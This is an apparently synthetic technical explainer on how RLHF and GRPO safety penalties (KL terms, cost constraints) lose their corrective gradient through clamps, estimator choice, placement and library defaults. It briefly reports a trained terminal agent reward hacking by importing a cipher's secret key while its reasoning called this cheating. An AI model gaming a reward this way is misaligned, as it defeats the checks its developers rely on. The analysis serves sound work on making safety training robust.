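# How clipping, normalization, early stopping and low precision can disable safety penalties in language-model training

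## What a safety penalty does inside a training step

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgments of its answers instead of on example text. Developers first train the model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers and collect human comparisons between pairs of answers. They use the comparisons to train a separate network, the reward model, which scores answers. In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training code adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, many developers now use that program (a verifier) instead of the reward model.

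This stage involves three versions of the language model. The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over the next token (a word or piece of a word). The reference model is a frozen copy, usually of the fine-tuned model from just before reinforcement learning began. The sampling policy is the version that generated the current batch of answers. It often differs slightly from the current policy, because trainers reuse a batch for several updates and because large systems use separate software to generate text and to compute updates.

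### What the penalty and the constraint prevent

A reward model only approximates human judgment, and training can widen the gap. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how the learned score usually keeps climbing, while quality as people would judge it improves for a time and then falls. Lambert's *Regularization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, lists symptoms such as repeated text, language switching, strings of special characters, and readable mathematical reasoning that ends in a badly wrong answer.

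The standard guard is a charge for moving away from the reference model. The trainer maximizes

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,[R(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $R$ the reward, $\pi_\theta$ the policy with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence: the average, over answers that the policy itself writes, of $\log \pi_\theta(y|x)-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favors text that the reference model finds unlikely. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price.

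Lambert shows that the policy that maximizes this objective is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(R/\beta)$ and rescaled to sum to one. At $\beta=0.1$, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, so even a working penalty with this coefficient still allows the policy to move well away from the reference model. At $\beta=0$, the reference model drops out of the objective, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

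A constraint aims at harm more directly. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a cost model alongside the reward model, with positive scores for harmful answers and negative scores for harmless ones. Their motivating example is a user who asks how to become a serial killer: the answer with a plan wins on helpfulness and the refusal wins on harmlessness, so a single score blurs the two. They maximize expected reward $J_R$ subject to $J_C=\mathbb{E}[C]+d\le 0$, where $C$ is the cost and $d$ sets how strict the limit is. To solve this they turn the limit into a penalty with a movable weight, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

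$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \big[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda\,J_C(\theta)\big]$$

Training alternates between updating the weights and updating the multiplier $\lambda$. While the average cost exceeds the limit, $\lambda$ rises, which increases the penalty for harm. Once the policy meets the limit, $\lambda$ falls.

The KL penalty and the cost limit fail in different ways. The KL penalty needs no measure of harm because it penalizes every departure from the reference model, including useful ones. A cost limit allows harmless departures, but it is only as reliable as the cost model. Some designs use both. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), for example, sets thresholds on secondary objectives and also keeps a KL term to the reference model.

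### PPO and GRPO

Most of this training code descends from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced for simulated robots and Atari games. PPO weights each token by its advantage, meaning how much better the outcome was than a baseline predicted. In language-model training, the baseline usually comes from an additional network, the critic. PPO makes tokens with positive advantage more likely and tokens with negative advantage less likely. To make several updates from one batch without damaging the policy, it tracks the importance ratio, which is the current policy's probability for a token divided by the probability under the policy that sampled it. Once that ratio has moved more than a set amount from 1 (typically 20 percent) in the direction the advantage favors, the token stops contributing to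 the update.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops PPO's critic. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers (64 in the original experiments), subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in an answer gets the resulting number as its advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's ratio clipping and adds a penalty on KL divergence from the reference model, with $\beta=0.04$ in the original run.

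### One training step in order

Most implementations perform the operations below in roughly this order. The example follows a single token whose probability is 0.02 under the reference model, 0.28 under the sampling policy, and 0.30 under the current policy.

1. The trainer runs the policy and the reference model over the finished answers and looks up the log-probability that each assigns to every token.
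2. It estimates the KL. An exact value would need the whole vocabulary at every position, so most trainers use only the tokens in the answer. The simplest estimate is the log-ratio, here $\ln(0.30/0.02)$, or about 2.7 nats. (This estimate goes by the name k1; k2 and k3 are common alternatives.)
3. The reward model or verifier scores the answer, usually once, at the last token. In PPO-style RLHF the trainer now subtracts $\beta$ times the log-ratio from the reward at every token. With $\beta=0.04$ the example token costs about 0.11.
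4. The code normalizes rewards by subtracting a mean and often dividing by a standard deviation.
5. It computes advantages. In GRPO the normalized reward already is the advantage.
6. It computes the importance ratio, here $0.30/0.28$ or about 1.07, and clips it.
7. A mask removes tokens that should not count, such as padding and the output of tools. Newer recipes also mask tokens on which the policy and the sampling policy disagree too much. GRPO-style trainers add $\beta$ times the KL estimate to each token's loss at about this point.
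8. The backward pass differentiates the loss and produces one gradient vector for the weights. The reward's share and the penalty's share are now a single sum.
9. If that vector is longer than a set limit, the trainer shrinks all of it. Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Tmax*, an open recipe for models that operate a computer terminal, set the limit at 1.0.
10. The optimizer, usually AdamW, rescales each coordinate by a running estimate of its recent size and changes the weights.

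A penalty can therefore enter at step 3, in the reward, or at step 7, in the loss. In the reward, it becomes part of the advantage, and whatever rescales, clips or masks the advantage does the same to the penalty. In the loss, it skips steps 4 to 6. The GRPO formula places the KL term outside the clipped expression, and *DeepSeekMath* gives a simpler advantage calculation as the reason. The penalty then corrects the policy only through the gradient of the KL estimate, so any operation that makes the estimate constant also removes the correction. A cost model's score has to act through the advantage, as the reward does, because it is a number assigned to finished text and has no derivative with respect to the policy's weights. Gradient clipping, the optimizer and numerical precision affect all of these penalties.

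### Drift from the reference model and drift from the sampling policy

The example token is fifteen times as likely under the current policy as under the reference model, but only 1.07 times as likely as under the sampling policy, so PPO's clip does not affect it.

Newer safeguards would also let the example token through. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces DPPO, which replaces the ratio test with a mask based on an estimate of how far the whole distribution has moved. The version in Tmax uses the absolute change in the sampled token's probability, with a threshold of 0.1, and the example token has moved by 0.02. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large open-weight model, describes a mask for a different mismatch. It drops a token if the probabilities that the training software and the text-generating software compute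 for it differ by more than a factor of two.

Engineers have good reasons to monitor how far the policy drifts from the sampling policy. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a 2026 lecture, Lambert argues that this drift breaks runs in long tool-using tasks, and reports that instabilities in Tmax grew past ten assistant turns and were absent below five. But the sampling policy is updated along with the policy, so each fresh batch resets the ratio between them to about one, and only a comparison with a fixed model can detect change that accumulates across batches. For example, a token whose probability rises by 20 percent per batch stays at the edge of PPO's limit, yet after twenty batches it is 38 times as likely as at the start.

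Drift from the old policy and drift from a reference model are easy to confuse because papers use similar terms for both. The KL penalty in the 2017 PPO paper measures distance from the old policy and involves no reference model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) gives its GRPO baseline a KL penalty with $\beta=0.04$, the same value as in DeepSeekMath, but measures it from the sampling policy because its controlled experiments have no separate reference model. In the GLM-5 report, $\beta=2$ is the bound of the mask. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, part of the documentation for the widely used open-source training library TRL, mistakenly describes ratio clipping as keeping updates near the "reference policy", although the formula beside it divides by the old policy. A KL setting and a $\beta$ in a configuration file therefore don't show which drift the run controls.

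### The corrective gradient and how it fails

*Advantage Matching* (2026) splits the gradient of the penalized objective into a reward part and a penalty part:

$$\nabla J=\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal R]-\beta\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal K]$$

where $\mathcal K$ adds up the log-ratios along an answer. The corrective gradient is $-\beta\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal K]$, the share of the update that pulls the policy back. For one token position it takes a simple form. Write $d$ for the log-ratio. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the policy's own samples, which leaves

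$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[d]=\mathbb{E}\,[\,d\;\nabla\log\pi_\theta\,]$$

The penalty thus pushes down a sampled token's log-probability with strength $\beta d$, where $d$ is the token's log-ratio. If the reward pushes it up with constant strength $g$, the policy settles at roughly $d=g/\beta$, where the two pushes balance.

Each failure can be described by comparing the push with that straight line. The corrective gradient is zeroed when the push drops to zero beyond some deviation, so the penalty neither resists further drift past that point nor brings the policy back. It is saturated when the push stops growing at some ceiling. The penalty still pulls the policy back, but a reward stronger than the ceiling exceeds that pull at every distance, so there is no balance point. It is diluted when the push keeps its shape but shrinks relative to the reward. A balance point still exists, but it is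 further out. A tenfold dilution moves it to ten times the log-ratio, unless the token's probability reaches one first.

*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) draws the same kind of curve for drift from the sampling policy. Under PPO and DPPO, an update that moves a token further away has weight 1 inside the boundary and 0 outside, which stops the update but doesn't correct the drift. The paper's method instead uses the weight $1-D/\delta$, where $D$ is the change in the token's probability and $\delta$ is the boundary. With $\delta=0.2$, a change of 0.1 halves the update, and a change of 0.3 gives a weight of $-0.5$, which reverses it. In the paper's experiments, training was more stable with this smooth weight than with the 0-or-1 weight. The result concerns the sampling policy, so it applies to reference-model penalties only by analogy, but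 the distinction between stopping an update and correcting the policy is the same.

A single clamp can reduce a penalty's gradient to zero while the penalty itself stays large. Suppose the loss includes a penalty equal to half the squared log-ratio, whose derivative is the log-ratio itself, and a programmer caps the penalty at 10 so that a few extreme tokens can't make the loss too large.

| Log-ratio $d$ (nats) | Penalty before the clamp | Penalty after the clamp | Gradient with respect to log-probability |
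|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 | 32 | 10 | 0 |

At a log-ratio of 8 nats, the policy assigns the token about 3,000 times the probability that the reference model does. The logged penalty is at its maximum, but the corrective gradient is exactly zero because a clamp is flat outside its range. Tokens at 2 nats, which hardly need correcting, still get the full corrective gradient. If the programmer instead caps the log-ratio where it enters the reward, the code uses the penalty only as a number and never differentiates it. The penalty then stops growing at the cap but still pushes against the token with constant strength.

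Practitioners watch the KL curve, and Lambert notes that a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. But the curve plots the third column of the table and doesn't show the fourth, which the policy responds to.

### Runs that use no penalty at all

The main objection to worrying about any of this is that many successful runs use no KL penalty. TRL sets $\beta$ to 0.0 by default, and Hugging Face cites several studies in which the KL term was "not essential for training with GRPO" to justify the choice. Its *Paper Index*, which collects settings for reproducing published work, lists $\beta=0$ for the GRPO variants GSPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO and for the Lite PPO recipe. It lists 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1 and INTELLECT-2, a fortieth of DeepSeekMath's value.

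Training without a KL penalty has continued through 2026. *GLM-5* reports removing the KL term from its reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". According to Lambert, the Kimi models from K2 to K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. Tmax uses $\beta=0$. Lambert, a co-author, says that when the team tested a small KL penalty, it made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. *Terminal-RSI* (October 2026), a recipe for terminal agents, uses a clipped PPO objective with no KL penalty.

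The case for dropping the penalty looks strong for mathematics and code with sound checks. A verifier that checks a sum leaves less to exploit than a learned model of human preferences. Training on the policy's own samples also tends to find solutions near the starting point, even without a penalty. Lambert shows a run of about a million episodes at $\beta=0$ in which the reward climbs while the KL to the reference model rises, then levels off and fluctuates.

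It looks weaker where the checks are poor. When Ivison and colleagues had a language model audit their 14,601 draft tasks, it rated 76 percent of the verifiers too weak to enforce a correct solution, and the team rewrote most of those verifiers before the final training run. A light check of the trained 9-billion-parameter model still found two clear cases of reward hacking. In one, the model imported a cipher's secret key instead of attacking the cipher, and submitted the result even though its reasoning described this as cheating. Both attempts scored zero, and the team does not settle what effect the recipe had.

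Some 2026 experiments also show that the penalty can help. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, a run without the penalty ($\beta=0$) lost most of its entropy (the spread of its next-token choices) within 40 steps, falling from about 0.40 to 0.10, and accuracy later stalled. Setting $\beta$ to 0.005, then 0.001, then zero from step 80 through the end of training prevented the early collapse. In *Where to Look* (2026), on models that must navigate to a given viewpoint, GRPO lowered the starting model's success rate at both penalty settings tried, from 24.8 percent to 15.0 at $\beta=0.05$ and to 9.4 at the weaker $\beta=0.01$. These are single configurations on narrow tasks, so they show only that the penalty matters in some set-ups.

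As of late 2026, whether developers use a reference-model penalty depends largely on where the reward comes from. Reasoning and agent recipes with verifiers often omit it, while Lambert's textbook still describes it as part of most RLHF implementations. Projects that keep the penalty do so to prevent specific problems. For example, *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for catalytic materials, uses it to guard against language degradation, format drift and "exploitative outputs". A team that sets $\beta$ to zero knows the penalty is off and can look for protection elsewhere. The failures described above affect runs whose developers set a positive $\beta$, or a cost limit, and rely on it.

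TRL sets $\beta$ to 0 by default and logs the KL to the reference model only when $\beta$ is nonzero. A team that doesn't notice this default trains with no KL penalty and has no curve that would show the model drifting from the reference.

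## How the KL estimator and its placement set the corrective gradient

A positive $\beta$ turns the penalty on, but the penalty's gradient also depends on two choices in the code. The first is the formula that estimates the KL from the log-probabilities of sampled tokens. The second is whether that estimate enters the reward, as a plain number, or the loss, where the code differentiates it. Some common combinations give a gradient that stops growing as the model drifts further from the reference, and one gives a gradient that averages to zero.

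### Three estimators and their derivatives

For a sampled token, let $u=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}-\log\pi_\theta$, which is the log-ratio $d$ with its sign reversed. John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper, described three estimators in a blog post that later papers cite:

$$k_1=-u,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12u^2,\qquad k_3=e^{u}-1-u$$

The KL is defined as the average of k1 over the policy's samples. The estimator k3 adds $e^u-1$ to k1, where $e^u$ is the reference probability divided by the policy's probability. That ratio averages to 1 over the policy's samples, so k3 has the same mean as k1. The mean of k2 differs from the KL, though only slightly when the two models nearly agree.

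The gradients follow from the chain rule. Only $\log\pi_\theta$ depends on the weights, and $u$ falls by one nat for each nat that $\log\pi_\theta$ rises, so

$$\frac{\partial k_1}{\partial\log\pi_\theta}=1,\qquad \frac{\partial k_2}{\partial\log\pi_\theta}=-u,\qquad \frac{\partial k_3}{\partial\log\pi_\theta}=1-e^{u}$$

The trainer minimizes the loss, so a positive derivative lowers the token's probability and a negative one raises it.

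| Log-ratio $d$ (nats) | Policy's probability relative to reference | k2 value | k3 value | k1 derivative | k2 derivative | k3 derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 0.5 | 0.37 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 148 times | 12.5 | 4.01 | 1 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 50 | 9.00 | 1 | 10 | 0.99995 |
| −5 | 1/148 | 12.5 | 142.4 | 1 | −5 | −147.4 |

The k2 derivative grows in proportion to the log-ratio, while the k3 derivative levels off just below 1, so the k3 gradient saturates even without a clamp. Suppose $\beta=0.04$ and the reward pushes a token up with a constant strength of 0.1. Under k2, the penalty balances the reward at a log-ratio of 2.5 nats, where the token is about twelve times as likely as under the reference model. Under k3, the downward push on that token can't exceed 0.04, so the reward's push is larger at every log-ratio.

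The last row shows the opposite problem, where the policy has made a token much less likely than the reference model does. Here k3 pushes the token's probability back up about thirty times as hard as k2 does.

### What each gradient averages to

These derivatives apply to single sampled tokens, but training responds to their average. With k1 in the loss, every sampled token gets the same downward push, regardless of its probability under the reference model. These pushes cancel on average because probabilities must sum to one, which makes the expected gradient of the log-probability zero over the policy's own samples. The KL term therefore provides no expected correction, even though $\beta$ is positive and the logged KL curve looks sensible.

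With k3, the 1 in $1-e^u$ is that same canceling term. What remains is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\!\left[\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}\nabla\log\pi_\theta\right]=-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta]=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that this is the gradient of the KL with the two models exchanged. Most papers call the exchanged version the forward KL and the intended one the reverse KL, but Tang and Munos call the exchanged version "reverse". The forward KL averages over text sampled from the reference model. It penalizes the policy heavily for giving such text very low probability, but very little for adding text that the reference model almost never writes.

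The difference matters for reward hacking. Tang and Munos give the policy that maximizes reward under a forward KL penalty as $\pi(y)=\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/(c-r(y))$, where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and an exploit earns one point more than any other answer, but the reference model writes it only once in a billion answers. Under the intended penalty, the exploit's odds rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, to about 1 in 45,000. Under the forward KL, the best policy writes the exploit 90 percent of the time, and that figure hardly changes if the reference model writes it once in a trillion answers. Training may never reach this policy, because it may never sample such a rare answer.

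The forward KL protects behavior that the reference model already has. Suppose the reference model refuses a certain request half the time and the policy now refuses once in 200 answers. If we treat the refusal as a single token, k3 gives each sampled refusal a derivative of −99, which pushes the refusal probability strongly back up. But this happens only when the policy samples a refusal, and a group of 64 answers has about a 73 percent chance of containing none.

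When k2 is in the loss, its average gradient is $\mathbb{E}[d\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$, which is exactly the corrective gradient of the intended KL, even though k2 is the only one of the three estimators whose value is biased.

### Penalty in the reward and penalty in the loss

When the estimate is part of the reward, the trainer multiplies it by $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, like any other reward. With k1 this gives $d\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, again the intended gradient. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss have the same expected gradient on fresh samples.

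Placement matters because the weights affect the average KL estimate in two ways. They change the estimate's value for a given token, and they change which tokens the policy samples. The full gradient includes both effects, but automatic differentiation of a penalty in the loss captures only the change in value, and a penalty in the reward captures only the change in sampling. For k1, the change in value averages to zero, so placing the penalty in the reward still gives the correct gradient. For k3, both effects are nonzero, so either placement alone gives the wrong gradient.

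In the reward, k3 can push a token's probability further from the reference model's. Because k3 is never negative, it penalizes a token for being too unlikely as well as for being too likely. At a log-ratio of −5, it subtracts $142\beta$ from the reward, which makes an already suppressed token rarer, whereas k1 adds $5\beta$ and helps the token recover. In expectation, k3 in the reward lowers the reverse KL but raises the forward KL.

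The equivalence between k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss assumes that a whole answer is one action, as in Liu and colleagues' analysis, but most code computes the penalty token by token. Tang and Munos show that token-level losses miss part of the gradient, because an early token also affects how far later tokens will drift. The full gradient multiplies each token's $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the answer. For example, an opening word with a log-ratio of zero might commit the policy to 50 further tokens with log-ratios of 2 nats each. Token-level k2 in the loss gives that word no corrective gradient, while k1 in the reward, with no discounting of later rewards, gives it a penalty of $100\beta$.

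A KL penalty in the reward can discourage the choice that leads to drift, while a token-level KL loss corrects only the tokens where drift appears. However, putting the penalty in the reward also subjects it to advantage normalization and clipping.

Some designs limit the gradient on purpose. Liu and colleagues suggest a penalty from the MiniMax-01 model for teams that want maximum stability. Its coefficient is the difference $\pi_\theta-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which lies between −1 and 1. If a token's probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, its log-probability increases by about 9.2 nats, but the coefficient is about 0.01. The bound prevents explosive updates, but the penalty does little to stop rare tokens from drifting.

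### Experiments with k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward

Experiments confirm that k1 in the loss does not hold the policy near the reference model. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on 7,300 mathematics prompts, taking one update per batch of 256 fresh answers and setting $\beta=0.5$. The curves with k1 in the loss were almost the same as those with no penalty. In a 7-billion-parameter version, the policy trained with k1 suddenly moved further from the reference model than the policy trained without a penalty.

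In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems, using fresh samples and $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. With k1 in the loss, the Llama runs became unstable at every setting except 0.1, and some of the Qwen runs did too. The likely explanation is noise, because the k1 gradients cancel on average but not within a single batch. Since $\beta$ multiplies this noise, raising $\beta$ in response to drift makes instability more likely without adding any correction.

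With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at all four values of $\beta$. Shah and colleagues also measured gradient bias on a toy model of binary sequences, small enough to compute the exact gradient. Of the four combinations they tested, k3 in the reward had the largest bias, and k1 in the reward had almost none.

### Experiments with k3 in the loss

The evidence on k3 in the loss, the form that GRPO uses, is more mixed and depends on how far the policy has moved.

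Close to the reference model, k3 works about as well as the correct gradient. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 7,500 MATH prompts with $\beta=0.001$, and the two methods produced similar curves of reward against KL. Tang and Munos suggest that the two directions of KL are nearly equal at such small distances. They expect a larger difference in long runs, which they did not test.

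At $\beta=0.5$, Liu and colleagues found that k2 in the loss kept the policy closer to the reference model than k3 did, with less variation in reward. But the average gap in log-probability in their comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model was only around a thousandth of a nat. At that distance the k2 and k3 derivatives are almost identical for a typical token, so the experiment provides little evidence about saturation at 5 or 10 nats. The heavy penalty also greatly reduced accuracy. The model averaged 19.0 percent on mathematics benchmarks before training and 41.4 percent after training without a penalty, but only 31.4 percent with k3 and 29.6 percent with k2.

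The clearest evidence that k3 works poorly far from the reference comes from distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a large one. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter model by minimizing the KL between them. The correct token-level gradient lowered the KL steadily, while k3 lowered it only a little. Gradients that also included each token's effect on later tokens lowered it even faster than the token-level gradient.

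The same pattern appeared in a toy problem with 100 possible answers. When the task was only to reduce the KL, k3 did so more slowly than the correct gradient, and k1 in the loss let the KL grow. When a reward was added, more samples per update brought runs with the correct gradient closer to the intended optimum. The k3 runs stopped improving at a larger error and approached the forward-KL optimum instead.

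Distillation differs somewhat from the situation a safety penalty faces, because the model starts far from its target and no reward pulls against the correction. The language-model experiments in these three papers that include a reward use tasks with checkable answers, mostly mathematics. They measure accuracy and stability, not whether k3 fails to restrain a policy that is exploiting a flawed reward model. The saturation is a mathematical fact, but its effect on harmful behavior is still an inference.

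### Accuracy on other tasks

Shah and colleagues also tested whether the estimator affects a model's performance outside its training task. They compared the two stable combinations, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, after 250 steps at $\beta=0.05$. The in-domain tests were two sets of mathematics problems, and the out-of-domain tests were college physics, chemistry and biology questions.

| Model | Relative gain of k1 in reward over k3 in loss, in-domain | Relative gain, out-of-domain |
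|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

Using k1 in the reward gives higher scores on both models, but only one of them gains more on unfamiliar tasks, so the results don't show that the correct gradient generally helps most there. It is also unclear why k1 does better. A weaker penalty probably doesn't explain k3's lower scores, because lowering $\beta$ improved the scores of both methods. Shah and colleagues measured the forward KL and the entropy during training, and neither explained the gap.

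A further test makes the gradient bias a more plausible cause. On fresh samples, putting k3 in both the reward and the loss gives the correct gradient, because each placement supplies one part of it. With $\beta=0.1$, Qwen2.5-7B trained this way outperformed the version with k3 only in the loss and had the best out-of-domain scores of the combinations tested.

Despite its flaws, k3 in the loss can stabilize training. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on arithmetic puzzles with $\beta=0.005$, using a text-generating copy of the model that lagged behind the trained one. Training became unstable without a penalty, but either k3 in the loss or k1 in the reward kept it stable.

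That stability does not hold in every setting. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) studies language models that do not write strictly one token after another. It found that k3 caused severe instability and gradient spikes, while training with k2 was smooth. The method works with whole answers, and $e^u$ can become enormous when $u$ adds up the differences across a long answer.

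### The case for k3

The argument for k3 is based on how well it measures the KL. A single k1 value can be negative, although a KL never is, and k1 values vary widely when the two models are close. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0.1 apart, the true KL is 0.005. The standard deviation of a single k1 sample is 20 times that value, compared with about 1.4 times for k3. k3 is therefore a good choice for getting a smooth KL curve from few samples.

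Training uses only the gradient of a loss, not its value. *KDRL* (2025), which combines distillation with reinforcement learning, notes that k3 has an unbiased value but a biased gradient, while k2 has a biased value but an unbiased gradient. The k1 estimator is the extreme case, since its value is unbiased but its gradient is useless when k1 is placed in the loss.

Even when used only to measure KL, k3 becomes less accurate once the policy has narrowed. Liu and colleagues compared a narrow bell curve with a wide reference, where the true KL was 1.13. Across four batches of 10,000 samples, k3 averaged between 0.66 and 0.98, with standard deviations from 1.5 to 27, while the k1 averages stayed within about 0.01 of the true value. k3 came out low because its average depends on rare samples with a very large $e^u$. A policy that has concentrated on a few unusual answers seldom produces those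 samples, so a k3 curve can understate the drift when the drift is large.

Researchers also disagree about whether using the forward direction is a mistake. Tang and Munos call it a bug, because its regularizing effect comes from a term that Schulman added only to reduce variance. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats both directions as legitimate and derives a matching loss for each. Developers ought to choose the direction deliberately. The forward KL might be a reasonable choice if they mainly fear losing existing behavior, but they should not choose it if they fear new exploits.

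Teams can also keep k3 as a measurement without using its gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) defines k3+, which has the value of k3 but the gradient of k2.

### Samples from an older policy

All the equivalences above assume that the current policy generated the samples, but when trainers reuse a batch, the samples come from an earlier policy. The standard correction multiplies each token's contribution by the importance ratio. PPO applies that ratio to the whole advantage, so it also weights any penalty in the reward, subject to clipping. Zhang and colleagues show that GRPO's separate KL term omits the ratio.

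Omitting the ratio weakens the correction on tokens whose probability has risen since sampling. If a token was sampled at a probability of 0.20 and now has a probability of 0.30, its penalty should be multiplied by 1.5. Without the ratio, the penalty is diluted, and the corrective gradient is a third too small. The k2 estimator also needs the ratio, since its gradient is exact only on fresh samples.

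When k1 is in the loss, training on old samples makes the penalty harmful instead of just useless. The penalty then lowers the probability of text sampled from a fixed earlier policy, which drives the current policy away from that earlier one. The effect is zero at the first update and grows as the two policies separate. It may help explain why Shah and colleagues saw worse instability with k1 in the loss when they split each batch into several updates.

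Zhang and colleagues report that one version of their corrected method brought Qwen3-4B to 50.7 percent on AIME25, a set of competition problems, at the end of training. GRPO reached 33.5 percent, and DAPO, a GRPO variant with no KL penalty, reached 44.7 percent. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the KL correction, because the method also changes the clipping and the reference model. The reference is a recent copy of the policy that the trainer periodically replaces, so the penalty slows drift but does not tie the policy to a fixed trusted model.

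*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large developer's open model, describes adopting the correction by multiplying k3 by the importance ratio. The reason given is that plain k3 puts unbounded weight on tokens that are much less likely under the policy than under the reference model (the last row of the first table), and the resulting noisy updates degrade the model's output. The report adds that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in areas such as mathematics.

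The same change also removes the saturation on the other side. Write $\rho$ for the importance ratio. Its derivative with respect to the log-probability is $\rho$ itself, so the product rule gives

$$\frac{\partial(\rho\,k_3)}{\partial\log\pi_\theta}=\rho\,\big(k_3+1-e^{u}\big)=-\rho\,u=\rho\,d$$

For a fresh sample with a log-ratio of 10 nats, the k3 value (9.00005) and the k3 derivative (0.99995) add up to exactly 10, which is the k2 derivative. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same result under the name K3++.

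The repair works only if the code differentiates the ratio $\rho$. On fresh samples $\rho$ equals 1, so a programmer might replace it with the constant 1 or detach it from the gradient calculation to save work. The loss would stay the same, but the corrective gradient at 10 nats would fall from 10 back to 1.

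## Clamps on the penalty and caps on its coefficient

In the first section's table, a hypothetical programmer capped a penalty at 10. Two public training libraries cap k3 at the same value, and similar limits apply to penalty coefficients.

### The k3 limits in verl and NeMo RL

verl is an open-source library, first released by ByteDance, for reinforcement learning on language models. Version 0.5 subtracts the policy's log-probability from the reference model's to get $u$, then clamps $u$ to the range from −20 to 20, with the comment "For numerical stability". It computes $e^u-u-1$ and clamps the result to the range from −10 to 10. Since k3 is never negative, only the upper limit of 10 has any effect.

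The limit on the result takes effect long before the limit on $u$. When the policy favors a token, k3 is almost exactly the log-ratio minus 1, so it reaches 10 at a log-ratio of 11 nats, where the token is about 60,000 times as likely as under the reference model. When the policy suppresses a token, the exponential term dominates, and k3 reaches 10 at only −2.6 nats, where the token is about 1/13.6 as likely as under the reference model.

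A token beyond either limit contributes zero gradient if k3 is in the loss, but if k3 is in the reward, its penalty stays at $10\beta$. This cap helps with suppressed tokens, because k3 in the reward pushes their probability down further. At a log-ratio of −5, the clamp reduces that harmful push from $142\beta$ to $10\beta$. verl also has a function that subtracts k1 from the reward without a clamp.

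NVIDIA's NeMo RL library has the same two limits. Its documentation page, *nemo_rl.algorithms.utils*, describes a function, `calculate_kl`, whose limits default to 20 for the log-ratio and 10 for the result. Setting either limit to `None` turns it off. According to the page, when the log-ratio limit applies to a token, the function also detaches that token's importance weight, so the clamp suppresses both gradients.

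These settings are separate from the choice of estimator, so switching from k3 to k2 for a better gradient leaves the default output limit of 10 in place. k2 grows with the square of the log-ratio and reaches that limit at about 4.5 nats, where a favored token is only 87 times as likely as under the reference model. k2 therefore stops correcting such tokens at a much smaller log-ratio than k3 does.

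The limit also cancels the correction in DeepSeek-V3.2, which multiplies k3 by the importance ratio so that the gradient grows with the log-ratio. On fresh samples, the corrected gradient is almost 11 just below the limit and zero just above it.

### Why the clamp exists

In 32-bit arithmetic, $e^u$ overflows to infinity once $u$ exceeds about 88, and a single infinite value can ruin an update. NVIDIA describes one way extreme values arise. The text-generating software samples only from a shortlist of likely tokens. The training software computes slightly different probabilities, so a sampled token may fall outside the training software's shortlist and get a log-probability of minus infinity.

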